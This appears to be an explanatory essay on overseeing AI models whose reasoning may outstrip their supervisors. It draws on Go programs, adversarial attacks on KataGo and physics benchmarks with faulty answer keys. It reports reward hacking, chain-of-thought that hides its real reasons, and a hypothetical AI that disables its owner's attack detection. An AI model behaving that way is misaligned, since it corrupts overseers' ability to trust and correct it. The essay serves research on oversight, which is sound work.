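# Supervising a model's reasons when they may be better than the overseer's

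## What supervising a model's reasons assumes

Supervising a model's reasons means training an AI model on how it reaches its answers as well as on whether they are right. The overseer is the person or model whose judgement determines the other model's reward. A model's reasons are the considerations that lead it to an answer or action, and they may differ from the ones it states. Developers supervise reasons mainly in language models that write out their working, because an overseer who spots a bad method can discourage it before it does harm. But overseers can reward only the good reasons they recognise, and models have already found better strategies than their supervisors knew in Go, chess, mathematics and some sciences. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, strong players at first thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake.

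### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. For example, a language model might write a dozen answers to the same maths problem. A program compares each with the answer key, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to produce text like the successful attempts more often. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can find solutions that nobody knew.

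Many such models write a reasoning trace, which is the text they produce before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is needed, gets 13 cm from Pythagoras's theorem, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

A trainer can reward a model for its final answer alone, giving it a point if the answer matches the key, regardless of the earlier steps. This is an example of outcome grounding, which means rewarding or trusting a model based on results that do not depend on the overseer's opinion of its reasons, such as a won game or a storm's actual path. The trainer can also give a process reward, which is a reward for individual steps of reasoning apart from the final result, so that the Pythagoras step receives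 separate credit. People cannot mark millions of steps, so developers often train a process reward model to score them. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a learner under outcome supervision as receiving a chain of steps and one verdict, and having to infer which steps were valid from how the verdicts vary. Under process supervision, as the paper describes it, the learner also receives a label for each step.

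Outcome checks are easy to run and hard to dispute, but it is still worth checking a model's reasons, because a right answer can come from a method that will fail next time. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answering a question about a picture of magnets chose the correct option by luck. Its working said the first pair attracted each other, north pole to south, when the picture showed two south poles face to face. Training on the final answer alone would reward that attempt and make the misreading more likely, and the same misreading could give a wrong answer on another picture. In explaining why step-level supervision caught on, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that labels on steps often reveal errors of this sort that final answers hide.

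A model can also reward hack, which means earning a high reward by exploiting an error in how the reward is measured. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, gives a simple example. The trainer gives some reward for a correct answer and some for putting the answer in a box. If the problems are still too hard for the model, it can earn only the reward for using the box, and training soon produces neat, confident, boxed answers that are wrong.

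Right answers reached by luck or an improper method are not rare on hard problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, numerical search or working back from a remembered result when the problem called for a derivation. A panel of three language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Among answers that a marker would have credited as correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for the best of eleven models to 44.1% for the worst.

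Compared with labels from PhD-level experts, the detector missed 39% of the hacks and flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds for that reason, but a detector with those error rates would overcount hacks wherever they made up less than about 30% of solutions. The study measured benchmark answers, not training runs, but a training reward that compares final answers with a key has the same blind spot as a benchmark that does so.

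### The assumption

Supervision of reasons is meant to cover that blind spot, but it can do so only if the overseer can tell good reasons from bad ones as well as read them. *The Critical Horizon* points out that in long chains of reasoning, the model's output is fully legible but lacks labels for whether each step is valid, and supplying those labels may take a human expert or formal verification.

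The definition of a hack that Ren and colleagues use shows how easy it is to make this assumption without noticing. For each problem, they posit a set of strategies that experts in the field accept as legitimate. A correct solution is a hack if it takes a shortcut from outside that set at an essential step. They deliberately allow methods that differ from the reference solution, but experts still decide which methods are legitimate.

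One of Ren and colleagues' examples is hard to classify without knowing the aim of the task. The problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it replaces the number theory that the problem should exercise and verifies only that the candidate fits. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The objection is fair if the task is meant to test number theory. If the aim is just to factor the number, the method is quick and conclusive, and an overseer who penalised it would be training the model to do worse.

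### Why no fixed mixture is enough

Rewarding a model partly for results and partly for approval can fail to make each reward compensate for the other's flaws, even when the balance between them is tuned. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose a model could learn any of three strategies. An ordinary one succeeds 60% of the time, and the overseer approves of it 90% of the time. A novel one is better, with 75% success, but the overseer mostly fails to see the point of it and approves 20% of the time. The third is a cheat. It scores 95% on the measured result, by exploiting a flaw in the measurement, and the overseer approves of it 10% of the time. The reward is

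reward = a × result + (1 − a) × approval,

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on results.

| Strategy | Measured result | Approval | Reward at a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.75 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.870 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.630 |
| Novel | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.255 | 0.475 | 0.613 | 0.695 |
| Cheat | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.525 | 0.738 | 0.865 |

The ordinary strategy earns 0.90 − 0.30a, the novel one 0.20 + 0.55a, and the cheat 0.10 + 0.85a. The novel strategy earns more than the ordinary one only when a exceeds about 0.82, but the cheat earns more than the novel strategy whenever a exceeds one third, so the novel strategy never earns the most. Training favours the ordinary strategy when a is below about 0.70 and the cheat when a is above that.

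Fixed mixtures occur in practice. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a small language model trained on school mathematics with a weight of 0.9 on process and 0.1 on outcome. If the process score stands in for approval, this corresponds to the a = 0.1 column, where the novel strategy earns less than a third as much as the ordinary one. The same experiments suggest that approving steps one at a time has problems even when the reasoning isn't novel. Models trained on process rewards alone often wrote reasoning that contradicted itself even though each step looked plausible.

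Some value of a would select the novel strategy if the overseer came to approve of it more than about 56% of the time. If a better measurement brought the cheat's score below 75%, any a above 0.82 would select the novel strategy, short of ignoring approval altogether. Rejecting any strategy that the overseer approves of less than 15% of the time, then rewarding results among the rest, would work here without either change, but only because the cut-off falls between 10% and 20%. Nobody would know to put it there without already knowing which strategy was the cheat, and that information has to come from somewhere other than the two scores.

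### Informed oversight

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "informed oversight" for the general problem of how an overseer can give the right rewards to a system that knows things the overseer does not. The problem can arise even when the overseer is at least as intelligent as the system. In Christiano's original example, the overseer wants a system to produce original work, and the system plagiarises. Even if the overseer is the better critic, they may not have read the book the system copied.

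Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, puts this in symbols. An agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). B wants A to maximise some measure of value U. If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make, then pursuing the reward is equivalent to pursuing U. But A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B has not had. Suppose A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and gives B a fragment of its solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions disagree with A's fragment, so B cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any full solution.

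A could settle the matter by showing the rest of the grid. A has no such remedy in another of Arbital's examples, where B wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but cannot tell which pictures are clean. A commenter on the entry points out that there is a short proof that a picture hides a message, but no short proof that it doesn't. An honest agent therefore cannot clear itself by explaining, and someone else needs a motive to look for hidden messages. This is one reason people are interested in debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge.

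Christiano objects that refusing to reward whatever the overseer cannot follow would give up too much. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently rule out a large space of things the AI could have done. A developer who always rejects such proposals will fall behind one who does not. Rewarding good results instead brings back the problem of cheating. In another of Christiano's examples, an AI earns reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack on a computer network, and it learns to disable the owner's means of noticing one.

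### Knowing what the model knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano proposes that an overseer needs a property called ascription universality to escape this problem. Roughly, this means that the overseer knows whatever the overseen computation knows. Defining the property exactly takes some care, since it is unclear what a computation "knows", or what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another.

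We can learn the overseer's beliefs by asking, but the computation may not answer honestly or may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves in some positions might imply that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a turn gained or lost). The same moves would imply something else if we assumed that it was imitating a human player. The overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any of these interpretations produce. Christiano excludes only interpretations that themselves perform the difficult computation.

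As for "better informed", let E stand for the expectations of an onlooker, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those read into the computation. Then E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Whatever the onlooker learns about what the overseer and the computation believe, its best guess at X is the overseer's estimate. If the overseer's estimate is 10 and the computation's is 20, the onlooker guesses 10. No single overseer could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the complexity of the computation C and writes the overseer for C as A[C]. A family of overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

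The definition supports a short argument. Suppose the overseer rewards each action a by the value the overseer expects from it, r(a) = E₁[U(a)], and the trained model takes action a₁ over a₂ because a₁ gets a higher reward. Then the overseer expects more value from a₁, and an onlooker who trusts the overseer above the model must expect the same. The model may have had some further reason for choosing a₁, but if that reason were alarming, the overseer would have known of it and lowered the reward. The argument holds only while the model keeps choosing as it did in training. It also holds only from the onlooker's point of view, so an onlooker who is wrong about the overseer is not protected. As it stands, the definition also requires the overseer to know every particular fact that the onlooker knows. Christiano called it preliminary and hoped for a better one.

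One system that might meet this standard is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies, and so on. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu applied the idea to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited many of them to sudden insight. In one anecdote, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. Anyone can check that house 204 on a street of 288 is an answer by adding up each side (both come to 20,706), but this does not explain how Ramanujan thought of using a continued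 fraction. Zhu thought that explicit, verbal, step-by-step reasoning was enough to verify Ramanujan's results but saw no reason to believe that it could reproduce the intuition behind them.

A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* answered that Ramanujan probably didn't think so differently from other brilliant mathematicians, and that a process able to imitate today's best could imitate him too. Christiano's reply was more useful because it set a lower but sufficient requirement. An overseer may rely on an intuition just because it has worked. If Ramanujan's claims keep turning out true, that is evidence for the next one, and the overseer doesn't need to re-create the insight behind it. The hard case is a process that produces true statements to earn trust it will later exploit. Its record looks exactly like Ramanujan's, but the process knows something that its output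 does not reveal.

### What an overseer may lack

Real overseers fall short of universality in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

An overseer may lack the concept needed to understand a model's reasons. Christiano gives the example of a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table in which each entry is the probability that two propositions are both true, and the entries must be consistent with one another and with known facts. Of all the tables that meet these requirements, the program picks the one with the largest determinant and reads its forecast from the corner. Even if the program forecasts well and there is a sort of argument for why it should, finding that argument is an additional problem, and a version people could follow might be much longer than the program. Christiano doubts that every good strategy has a clean argument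 behind it. When a concept exists and people can learn it, the natural response is to teach it to the overseer. One proposal of this kind, imitative generalisation, searches for written knowledge that would let people make the model's good predictions themselves.

Sometimes the overseer could understand the concept but doesn't have enough time. A commenter on Zhu's question guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer a Ramanujan-like theorem prover before it could match it. The commenter added that the work required might grow far faster than the size of the prover, since it could mean untangling opaque algorithms and developing new theory to explain them. A trainer who has to score thousands of attempts an hour cannot wait for that. Helpers may let the overseer do more in the same time, if the work can be divided among them.

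In the plagiarism case, the overseer lacks evidence. They know what copying is and would quickly recognise it if shown the source passage. Giving the overseer the model's training data would not necessarily solve this, because a model distils regularities from more text than any person could read, and the overseer may not find them.

The last gap is in foresight. An overseer may understand an action, have time to think about it and have all the relevant documents, and still be unable to predict its result. Many actions work for reasons that are hard to discover even afterwards. Waiting for the result fills this gap better than any explanation could, provided the result arrives in time, a mistake is survivable and nobody can fake the measurement.

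In a post on the forum LessWrong about overseers weaker than the models they supervise, Ansh groups the remedies into two approaches. Scalable oversight strengthens the overseer, often by using copies of the supervised model as assistants or opponents. Weak-to-strong generalisation tries to get the model to learn the right lesson from a weak overseer's imperfect labels. Ansh would combine them, and adds that the subjects in which people can check answers are not always the easier ones. Designing secure cryptographic protocols, for example, may be as hard as making AI safe, but people have put far more work into it. A developer could therefore train a model on hard problems where checking is good and hope that the training carries over to subjects where checking is poor.

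### Stated reasons and real ones

In practice, the overseer sees a reasoning trace rather than the model's reasons themselves. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason is the one that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break it into conditions that the triangle problem can illustrate. The steps must matter to the answer, so a step fails this condition if negating it would leave the result unchanged. The answer must also depend on the steps. Suppose someone adds a false hint to the question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint. Its paragraph about Pythagoras is then not why it answered 32. The trace must also be complete, disclosing everything critical to the result, though not every internal operation. Barez and colleagues add soundness, meaning that the reasoning is correct by normal standards, but grant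 that this is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. This concession matters because an overseer wants a faithful record of the model's argument even when the argument is bad.

Traces fall short of this. In tests that Barez and colleagues review, experimenters put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. In another study, researchers examined the internal workings of the older Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". But when the researchers asked for its method, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

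Traces can still be useful. Some researchers think that hint tests overstate the problem, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of twelve open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did. Training can also make oversight harder, since pressure on stated reasons can change them without changing the behaviour.

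## Go: judging moves by who wins

A trainer who cannot rely on a model's stated reasons can ignore them and reward results. This has worked extremely well in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A short program can enforce the rules and count the final score, so the overseer needs no skill at Go.

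### Move 37

AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and won four. They played the second game on 10 March (Google's match log, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, 2016). At move 37 of that game, AlphaGo put a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side towards the centre. This common move is called a shoulder hit, but players normally make it closer to the edge of the board. Michael Redmond, a commentator with the highest professional rank, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Google later estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

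Opinion began to shift before the game was over. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised its developers. He didn't know what to make of the move either, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought of AlphaGo as just a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move and decided, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." An overseer who scored moves at first sight would have penalised move 37, but at least one expert could understand it with a little more time and the concepts he already had.

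AlphaGo won the game, but a single win is very weak evidence about the quality of any one of a couple of hundred moves. Stronger programs have since rated move 37 as good but no better than some alternatives, and their estimate of who is winning barely changes when AlphaGo plays it. Google estimated that Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as move 37. An overseer who marked down moves that people rarely play would have marked down both.

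### How a move gets its score

AlphaGo chose its moves by combining a guess about what a good player would do with an estimate of who would win. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that beat Lee Sedol had larger networks and was better trained to estimate who would win, but it worked in much the same way.

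DeepMind trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It got 57% right. DeepMind then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning, in which it played earlier versions of itself with the result of each game as its reward. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

A third network, the "value network", was trained to predict the winner from a position. Its training positions came from games that the improved policy network played against itself, and each was labelled with the result of its game. The label is crude, since a position that follows a blunder is still labelled a win if the player who blundered went on to win. Averaging over many positions removes that noise, but only if they come from separate games. When the developers used every position from a set of human games, the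 network memorised the results, because positions a move apart look almost the same and share a label. They fixed this by having the policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to search a tree of possible continuations. For each move it had considered, it stored the policy network's probability P, the number of times N it had tried the move, and the average value Q of the positions that followed. If four tries led to positions with winning chances of 62%, 58%, 66% and 54%, for example, Q would be 60%. AlphaGo valued each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. At each step, it followed the move with the highest total of

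Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

The bonus u directs early tries towards moves that people would play, and it shrinks as a move is tried more often. Suppose the policy network gives a routine move a 30% chance and an odd one a 0.01% chance. The routine move's bonus starts 3,000 times as large and falls to the level of the odd move's only after about 3,000 tries. If the odd move then leads to good positions, the search keeps returning to it because its average is high. AlphaGo finally plays the move it has tried most often.

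In AlphaGo's search, human judgement affects which moves the program examines first, but the estimated chance of winning gradually outweighs it as evidence comes in. In a fixed mixture of approval and results, human judgement would keep the same weight however much evidence there was. The network that imitated people guided the search better than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

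AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind announced in 2017, did without human games altogether. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable for some problems. The program started with a network of random weights that produced both move probabilities p and a value v. It played itself, running 1,600 simulated continuations before each move, and the rules determined the winner z, recorded as +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

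(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where π is the share of tries that the search gave to each move. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises giving a low probability to moves that the search favoured, and the third discourages memorisation by keeping the weights small. The updated network then guided the next round of games.

This works because search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, which gives the network something to imitate. The network's values are nearly random at first, but near the end of a game the search can reach finished boards, which the rules score exactly. Learning from these scores gives the network better values for earlier positions. Nobody ever has to explain why a move is good. Researchers who train models to do mathematics have borrowed part of the idea, scoring a step in a solution by how often attempts that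 continue from it succeed.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. But it was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn, so a teacher who judged its progress by the order in which people usually learn Go would have underrated it.

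### The cost of agreeing with people

In the same paper, Silver and colleagues came close to measuring directly how much playing strength is lost by training a network to match human judgement. They trained a second network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, but on moves from human games, then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was much stronger, and had overtaken the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. An overseer who gave a point for every move that matched the professional's would have given the weaker player about 11% more points.

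The self-taught network predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. Those figures come from the paper's table of results, but a sentence in its text reverses the comparison. If the table is right, self-play produced a network that was better at predicting who would win, even though it was worse at predicting the professionals' moves.

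Some of the gap in playing strength has other causes. The human-trained network learned from the games of amateurs, who were weaker than the professionals in the test. Its training also put only a hundredth as much weight on predicting winners as on predicting moves, to stop it memorising results. And requiring a network to copy experts is stricter than requiring their approval, since a professional can approve of a move they would never have found, as Fan Hui did. Rewarding only what experts approve of therefore probably loses less playing strength than copying them.

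A stronger network can also agree with people more. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, was stronger than the first network and matched 51.3% of the professionals' moves, up from 49.0%. It beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and used some hand-designed features, so the score reflects both differences. Master had won 60 straight online games against top professionals, so starting from human games hadn't stopped it from surpassing them.

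### How many games it takes

Game results are noisy, and the number of games needed to show that one strategy beats another rises quickly as the difference between them shrinks. Suppose a new version of a program wins 55% of its games against the old one. How many games would it take to show that the new version is better?

If the two versions were equally strong, the share of wins in n games would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For a conventional 5% significance test, the new version's share must exceed 0.5 by 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.98/√n. If its true win rate is 55%, it will clear that bar 80% of the time only when the bar is at least 0.84 standard deviations below 0.55, or about 0.42/√n. The gap of 0.05 therefore has to cover both margins:

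0.05 = (0.98 + 0.42)/√n, which gives n ≈ 780.

A 60% win rate needs only about 190 games, but a 51% win rate needs nearly 20,000.

DeepMind's machines played about 1,100 AlphaGo Zero training games a minute, so 780 games would have taken less than a minute. The developers used a looser test to decide whether a new version should take over generating the training games. It had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version. An equally strong version would pass by luck about 2% of the time, and a version with a true win rate of 55% would fail slightly more often than it passed. Missing a few good versions didn't matter much because another candidate was always on the way.

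AlphaGo's 4–1 win in Seoul did not by itself show that it was stronger than Lee, because in a match between two equally strong players, a given side would score 4–1 or better about 19% of the time. Its later 60–0 record against top professionals was enough to show that it was stronger.

Where results come only once a week, collecting 780 of them takes 15 years, which is too slow to be practical. Most fields also can't compare two options as directly as Go, where two programs can play each other. Two medical treatments or business plans usually need a separate series of trials each. Telling a 55% success rate from a 50% one then takes about 1,570 trials of each, or roughly 60 years at one trial a week in total.

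### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

The calculation also assumes that future games will resemble those already played. An opponent who looks for weaknesses can break that assumption, and no number of ordinary games will reveal the problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play. They trained attacking programs by having them play a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly and learn only from their own side of each game.

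The first attack exploited the scoring rules KataGo had trained under. These rules let a computer score any finished board, and they give a player no credit for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. After training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The attack stopped working once the researchers barred KataGo from passing before its territory was secure.

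The second attack is harder to dismiss as a technicality. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. At 4,096 "visits" per move (simulated continuations, the usual measure of search), KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but the attack won 97.3% of games against it. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

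The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's game records. Playing without a computer's help, the expert used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used ring attacks to beat several other top programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

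KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but not retrained versions of it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks. They also ran their own defence, with nine alternating rounds of training the attacker and the defender. The first three results in the table are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

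| KataGo version | Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | None | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Training on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of the same | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | More of the same | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | More of the same | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
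| Researchers' own | Nine alternating rounds | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Researchers' own | Nine alternating rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The new ring attack in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Humans find the variants of the ring similar and about equally easy to answer, but a KataGo network trained against some of them was still vulnerable to others.

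Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. They trained a professional-level program with a different design, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect the cause is self-play. A program whose only opponent has the same strengths and habits may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that fails badly on rings, and never face a player that exploits the flaw.

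The defences made attacks harder to carry out, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make them impractical. It is unsettled whether this has happened by 2026. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of over 97% when describing such attacks.

An overseer much weaker than KataGo could have caught this error, but only by knowing where to look. A novice who has heard about the attack can learn to defend against it, while KataGo's value estimate, trained on millions of game results, was wrong by almost the whole scale. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their programs found it.

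### What players have learned

Professionals now train with Go programs, and their play has changed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 using a measure they call strategic tension (*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, 2026). For each position, they treated groups of stones and disputed areas as nodes in a network. They had KataGo estimate how control of the board would shift if the player to move put a stone on a random empty point. Two nodes got a strong link if control of them tended to shift together. Tension is high when many strong links connect the board, so one move can affect several fights at once.

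Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. The peak coincides with AlphaGo's arrival, but the rise began eight years earlier. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise with an earlier generation of tree-search programs, though timing alone can't establish that the programs caused it. Higher tension doesn't by itself mean better play, since random moves produce more of it than professionals do, and among human players it falls as skill rises. Error rates are more informative. Professionals' error rates still climb through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while tournament programs' error rates seem to stay low. Players have taken up more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

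Studies that Cerioli and colleagues cite link exposure to AI with better and more novel moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. The change is easiest to see in openings, where some once-common corner sequences have almost disappeared. Many amateurs stopped playing them because AI programs rated them badly, though the players could not say what was wrong with them.

A program's score shows which move is better but not why, and there may be no short reason to give. A recent KataGo network, trained by self-play, gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, so the move seems to depend more on a general sense of which positions turn out well than on calculation. A professional can pick up some of that sense by playing and getting quick corrections, much as the network did. Chess researchers have tried a more deliberate method, extracting concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero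 and teaching them to grandmasters. Go players' reliance on the programs also has critics. The *‘AlphaGo’ directory* on Gwern.net lists a 2026 piece by Nuñez titled *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*.

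## Physics calculations and hurricane forecasts: judging science by its results

Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who won, but in science somebody has to find the right answer, and a reward for results is only as reliable as that person's work. Graders usually check a calculation in theoretical physics against another physicist's solution, which can be wrong, whereas they check a hurricane forecast against the path the hurricane took.

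### Fifty problems and their answer key

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 50 unpublished research calculations to AI agents, which are language models with tools such as web search and a computer to run code on. They asked physicists for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Contributors sometimes used unpublished results from their notes, but more often they altered a calculation from a recent paper. One problem was to redo a five-dimensional black-hole calculation in four dimensions, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

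Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so Chandra and colleagues put in specific values and asked for numbers to compare with the answer key. The grading ignored the reasoning. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The problem it missed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution includes fractional derivatives and a time delay, so it counts as a differential equation only in a broad sense, and no agent found an equation that fit. Each agent attempted the problems only once with web access and once without, so its score might change slightly on a rerun.

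Astra's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the key. Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts and found subtle errors in their original solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. A trainer who treated the original key as ground truth would have penalised Astra for these correct answers.

Rechecking the problems where the model's answer differs from the answer key can't reveal an error that both share. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

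### Correcting one answer

A question from Humanity's Last Exam illustrates such a correction. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that had been marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. In the Humanity's Last Exam question, one observer sees four stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135° from both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4. The official answer was −√2. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2.

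Write d₁₄ for 1 − cos θ₁₄, and likewise for the other pairs. In relativity, switching to a moving observer multiplies each d by one factor for each of its two stars. In the combination

(d₁₄ × d₂₃) / (d₃₄ × d₁₂),

each star appears once above the line and once below, so the factors cancel and both observers get the same value. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so that value is 1. For the second observer, therefore,

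d₁₄/d₃₄ = d₁₂/d₂₃ = (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

The model was right. The reviewers for this benchmark were physics PhD students, who saw the question, the official solution, the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI. The one who reviewed this question noticed that the official solution had the correct algebraic expression but got the final arithmetic wrong. Someone who knew no relativity could also have rejected the official answer, because 1 − cos θ is never negative and so the ratio can't be either.

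Faulty keys were common. On four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed 250 questions on which the original grading had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. In 143 cases the question or its key was faulty. In another 95 the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer, for example because the model wrote P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18. The model was wrong in only 12. These labels involve some judgement. Pairs of reviewers checked 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, mostly about whether the problem lay with the question or the grader.

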